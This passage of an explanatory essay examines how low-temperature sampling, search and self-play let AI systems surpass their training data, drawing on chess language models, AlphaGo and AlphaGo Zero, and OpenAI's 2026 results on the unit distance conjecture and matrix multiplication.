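When the success rates of the steps do multiply, the result is selection of individual steps. In the ten-step example, picking the best of 440 attempts with an exact verifier would also reach 35%, without any training. If the verifier could check each step, four tries per step would be enough to reach 52%.

For longer problems, selecting among whole solutions is no longer a realistic alternative. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right, the probability of a complete solution is about one in a quadrillion. Raising the chance for each step to 98% raises that probability to 36%. No practical sampling budget could have found the solution in the starting model, so the behaviour is new by the standard of effective support, even though every step in it was common. Selecting at every step could still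 find it, as it can for a robot.

Yuan and colleagues' result is a different case because the model already knew the individual functions well. RL selected and reinforced a way of combining them that the model sometimes used on short problems, and the network then generalised it to longer ones. Selecting among answers to one problem cannot by itself produce that generalisation.

In these experiments, that generalisation did not extend to inventing a strategy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also gave their model problems with an unknown starting number. One strategy builds an equation by applying the operations in order, then solves it. The other starts from the result and undoes the operations one by one, which is much more reliable on long problems and uses much the same arithmetic. A model whose supervised examples showed only the equation strategy solved 10.7% of the long problems before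 RL and 11.0% after. A model trained on examples of both strategies improved from 27% to 94%, mostly because RL taught it to choose the right one for each kind of problem.

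## Surpassing the people in the data in chess, Go and mathematics

The small language model that knew only one way to solve an equation did not discover another through practice. But chess and Go programs have beaten every player whose games they learned from, and in 2026 language models settled questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades. The chess result is the easiest to explain, because it requires only a change in how the model picks its moves.

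### Averaging away the mistakes of chess players

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained language models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in written records of online chess games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others had limits of 1300 and 1500. A rating estimates skill from results, and a player rated 200 above an opponent should take about 76% of the points in their games. The models received neither the rules nor a picture of the board, and a model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

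The researchers then varied the temperature T, a setting that usually raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1, the model draws moves in proportion to its learned probabilities. If it gives three moves 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first to 66%, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to more than 99%.

At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays its most probable move, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at roughly a 1500 rating. A player rated 1500 should score more than 90% of the points against one rated 1000. Neither model exceeded its limit when it sampled moves in proportion to their probabilities.

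Suppose three players each face the same three positions. Each plays the best move in two of them and blunders in the third, but they blunder in different positions. A model that copies them gives the best move a probability of two-thirds in every position, so it is right two-thirds of the time, as each player is. But the best move is always the most common one, so a model that plays the most common move is right every time.

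Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that copies the players' move frequencies exactly cannot beat the best player if every player contributes equally to the data for every position. The model's average score is then the average of the players' scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them. Sampling at low temperature avoids this limit by favoring the most probable moves instead of reproducing their frequencies. It can also improve on a single player who knows the best move but sometimes plays at random.

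Now suppose that two of the three players make the same blunder in the first position, and the third player blunders in the third position. Each player is still right two-thirds of the time. The most common move in the first position is the blunder, so the model is also right only two-thirds of the time. If the two players had made different blunders, the first position would have been a three-way tie.

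Records of real chess games rarely show several players choosing a move in the same position, because after about move 15 most positions occur only once. The network has to treat similar positions alike, so that one player's good move can outweigh another's mistake in a different game.

Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. The researchers used Stockfish, a strong chess program, to estimate how each move by the 1000 model changed its chance of winning. Low temperature raised this chance by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. One would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders.

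The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these games were not varied enough. In positions common enough to compare, players' choices varied most in the 1000 dataset and least in the 1500 one. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 has more systematic weaknesses, and voting doesn't remove those. Alternatively, a network this small, playing without a board, may be unable to get much above 1500 whatever games it learns from. Training a larger network on the same games would help tell these explanations apart.

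Low temperature also makes rare good moves rarer. If only 5% of players see a winning sacrifice, a model at a temperature of 1 still plays it occasionally, so best-of-N could find it, but at a temperature near zero the model almost never plays it. The researchers say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond any human expert.

### When the majority is wrong

A model can overcome a common misconception if people write more about what they understand. Suppose 10 of 100 people know the answer to a question and the other 90 share a false belief. If everyone writes about it equally often, false answers outnumber right ones 90 to 10. If the 90 write about it a tenth as often as the 10 do, right answers outnumber false ones 10 to 9.

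Abreu and colleagues tested this with more of their simulated experts, each of whom knew either 1% or 10% of the invented facts. Although each expert knew so little, the model answered accurately when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about topics they knew.

This kind of imbalance can help even without low temperature. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 10% of cryptography questions, while a cryptographer does the reverse. Each is right half the time overall. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that copies that text faithfully is right 74% of the time. The proof for chess doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that everyone contributes equally everywhere.

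In all these cases, someone in the data already knew the right answer or played the right move. Finding good moves that nobody in the data would play requires another source of information.

### How search improves on a policy's first choice

In Go, that source was the rules of the game, which determine what position follows each move and who has won at the end. In 2016, Silver, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. Its policy network learned from about 30 million positions in human games and predicted the human move 57% of the time. A value network, trained on positions from the program's games against itself, estimated who would win. AlphaGo used both networks to search ahead, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

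In the second game, AlphaGo played a move that DeepMind estimated a human would choose about one time in 10,000. Imitating the most common human move would never have produced it. AlphaGo chose it because its search rated the positions that followed highly.

Variety in the human data still mattered. After practicing against itself, the policy network won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only on human moves. But the human-trained version guided the search better. Silver and colleagues suggest this was because people play a more varied set of promising moves, while the stronger version concentrated on a single best one.

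A year later, AlphaGo Zero dispensed with human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It started with random weights and played against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. A simulation follows a line of play into the future and uses the value network to judge where it leads. At each position along the way, it takes the move with the highest

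average value so far + c × policy's probability × √(total tries) / (1 + tries of this move),

where c sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have worked out well, and the second favours moves that the policy likes or the search has neglected.

Suppose there are two legal moves. The policy gives the first a probability of 95% and the second 5%, but the second is better, with an average value of 0.60 against 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1. If c is 1 and an untried move counts as 0, the search first tries the second move after about 115 simulations. From then on, it tries that move more often. After 1,600 simulations, it has tried the second move about 1,350 times and the first about 250 times.

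These counts become the policy's training target, which pushes the second move's probability from 5% towards 84%, its share of the tries. The target is better than the policy's own choice because it accounts for later positions, including the opponent's likely replies. The value network trains on who won each game, so its estimates stay tied to results decided by the rules.

The next search starts from the improved policy and looks deeper into the lines that looked promising in the last round. If the policy gave a move zero probability, the formula would give it no exploration bonus, and the search might never find it. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixed random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%. Most of this noise affected only which moves the search examined, so it did far less harm than playing a random move a quarter of the time.

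### Why self-play is more than selecting from a fixed policy

A single search is close to selection, because it picks one of the legal moves, all of which have some probability under the policy. Repeating the process changes both the policy and the data. Each round of games reaches positions that the previous policy would rarely have reached, and the networks generalize from them to other positions.

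A player that chooses legal moves at random has some chance of playing a perfect game of Go, so perfect play is literally within its support. But with about 200 legal moves per turn, its chance of producing a particular game of 200 moves is about one in 10^460, so best-of-N selection from that player would be hopeless. Self-play reached strong Go because it improved the policy in small steps, and selection from each policy could find the next improvement.

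Self-play also guarantees that a Go program has wins to learn from. It wins about half its games against a copy of itself, however badly it plays, and the opponent gets harder to beat as the program improves. A language model has no successes to learn from on a problem it always fails.

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

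Search remained important after training. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, had a rating of 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when its network played its first choice without looking ahead. Training had moved some of what the searches found into the network, but far from all of it.

Self-play also leaves gaps in coverage, because it explores the positions that its own players tend to reach. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a program that learned mainly through self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it was weak enough for amateurs to beat. One of its methods was to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which KataGo then failed to defend.

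### A disproof built from known tools

Mathematics has no opponent to practise against, but proofs, like games, have exact rules. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A plain square grid gives about 2n pairs, and Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives slightly more. He conjectured that, for any fixed δ > 0, no arrangement could reach n^(1 + δ) pairs once n is large enough. The model constructed arrangements that reach n^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ > 0 and arbitrarily large n, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

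Each point in Erdős's grid can be written as a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Many of these numbers lie on the same circle around zero, so many pairs of points in the grid are the same distance apart. The model replaced these numbers with a series of more complicated number systems, which contain many more numbers of size exactly 1. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, a companion paper by nine mathematicians, explains the proof. It identifies letting these systems grow without limit as a new ingredient. The theorems that guarantee suitable systems were already well known in number theory.

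The result is therefore a new combination of known tools, and it contradicted what most experts believed. Training a model to give the most common expert opinion would have produced the wrong answer, just as voting fails when chess players share a mistake. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, thinks people missed the construction because it was unlikely that someone would spend serious time trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to generalise the grid, and know enough number theory to complete the construction.

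The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics or given it a program for searching through proof strategies. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics in one shot, and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the presentation.

A model that produces a proof in one shot may still have searched for it. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, where it can try an approach, find a flaw and turn to another. One passage from this model's reasoning concludes that "number fields deserve a closer look". Trying approaches in this way may work much like choosing at every step, with the model's own judgement as the verifier, and it could reach proofs that the model would almost never write directly.

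Tim Gowers, another of the nine, proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. If the shortest sufficient set of hints is k bits long, an expert without hints could try all 2^k possibilities, with a success rate of about one in 2^k per try. That is about one in 1,000 for 10 bits and one in a billion for 30. Gowers guesses that this disproof needed only a short set, starting with "look for a counterexample" and "take the best known construction and generalize it". He was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea. But he expected AI to solve problems soon that would be harder to explain away.

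### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Six months later, an OpenAI model proved a general statement of the kind Gowers had in mind. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the obvious way takes about n^3 operations. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and the smallest achievable power became known as the exponent of matrix multiplication. By 2024, researchers had lowered the best known upper bound on the exponent to about 2.371. The computer scientist François Le Gall said in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) that improvements since 1987 had been small and extremely difficult to obtain. Many researchers expected the exponent to be 2.

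On October 2, 2026, OpenAI released a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, and on November 24 it released a proof that no method can do better. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the October result used a theory of Strassen's in a new way. Several mathematicians soon found their own proofs of the October result or extended it to other number systems. The computer scientist Amir Shpilka wrote an explicit version of the algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

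The November proof has to rule out every possible algorithm. It assumes that some algorithm beats 9/4, then uses that algorithm to shrink a network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating this step would eventually make the network smaller than a minimum size OpenAI proved separately, which is a contradiction. The proof is 111 pages long, and OpenAI also formalised the value of the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

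No expert had written down the answer, and the common expectation was wrong, so the model could not have succeeded by averaging opinions or retrieving a known proof. Together with the unit distance result, this success shows that a language model can go beyond what people have published.

But people can disagree about where that record ends. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. A proof that appears in no journal can still draw on ideas that someone had already worked out, so searching the published literature cannot fully establish what a model added.

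### What the published figures say about likelihood

None of this shows how likely these models were to succeed. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because companies often don't disclose the failures. They therefore chose 68 difficult open problems in advance and gave five AI systems one attempt at each, with up to $300 to spend per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. These scores may underestimate mathematical ability, because a solution counted only if the system also wrote it in Lean.

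OpenAI has disclosed some of the information needed to calculate the model's success rate. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company released 722 papers in 372 groups in October and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model solved about 9%. It could be that the model always solves 9% of such problems and never solves the rest, or that it has a 9% chance of solving each one.

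OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. That figure covers only the successes, but if the failed problems took just as long, the total is about 32 hours for each group of results, which is still very little for research mathematics.

OpenAI also measured how its models' success rate on the unit distance problem changed with the amount of computing. MindStudio's *Did an Unreleased OpenAI Model Solve 10 Open Math Problems?* repeats a success rate of about 48% for single attempts, but this figure comes from unconfirmed commentary. If the figure is right, the proof was well within that model's effective support.

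But even if the 48% were confirmed, it would measure the finished model, so it wouldn't show how much of that success came from RL. OpenAI has published no pass@k tests on these problems for the model before RL.
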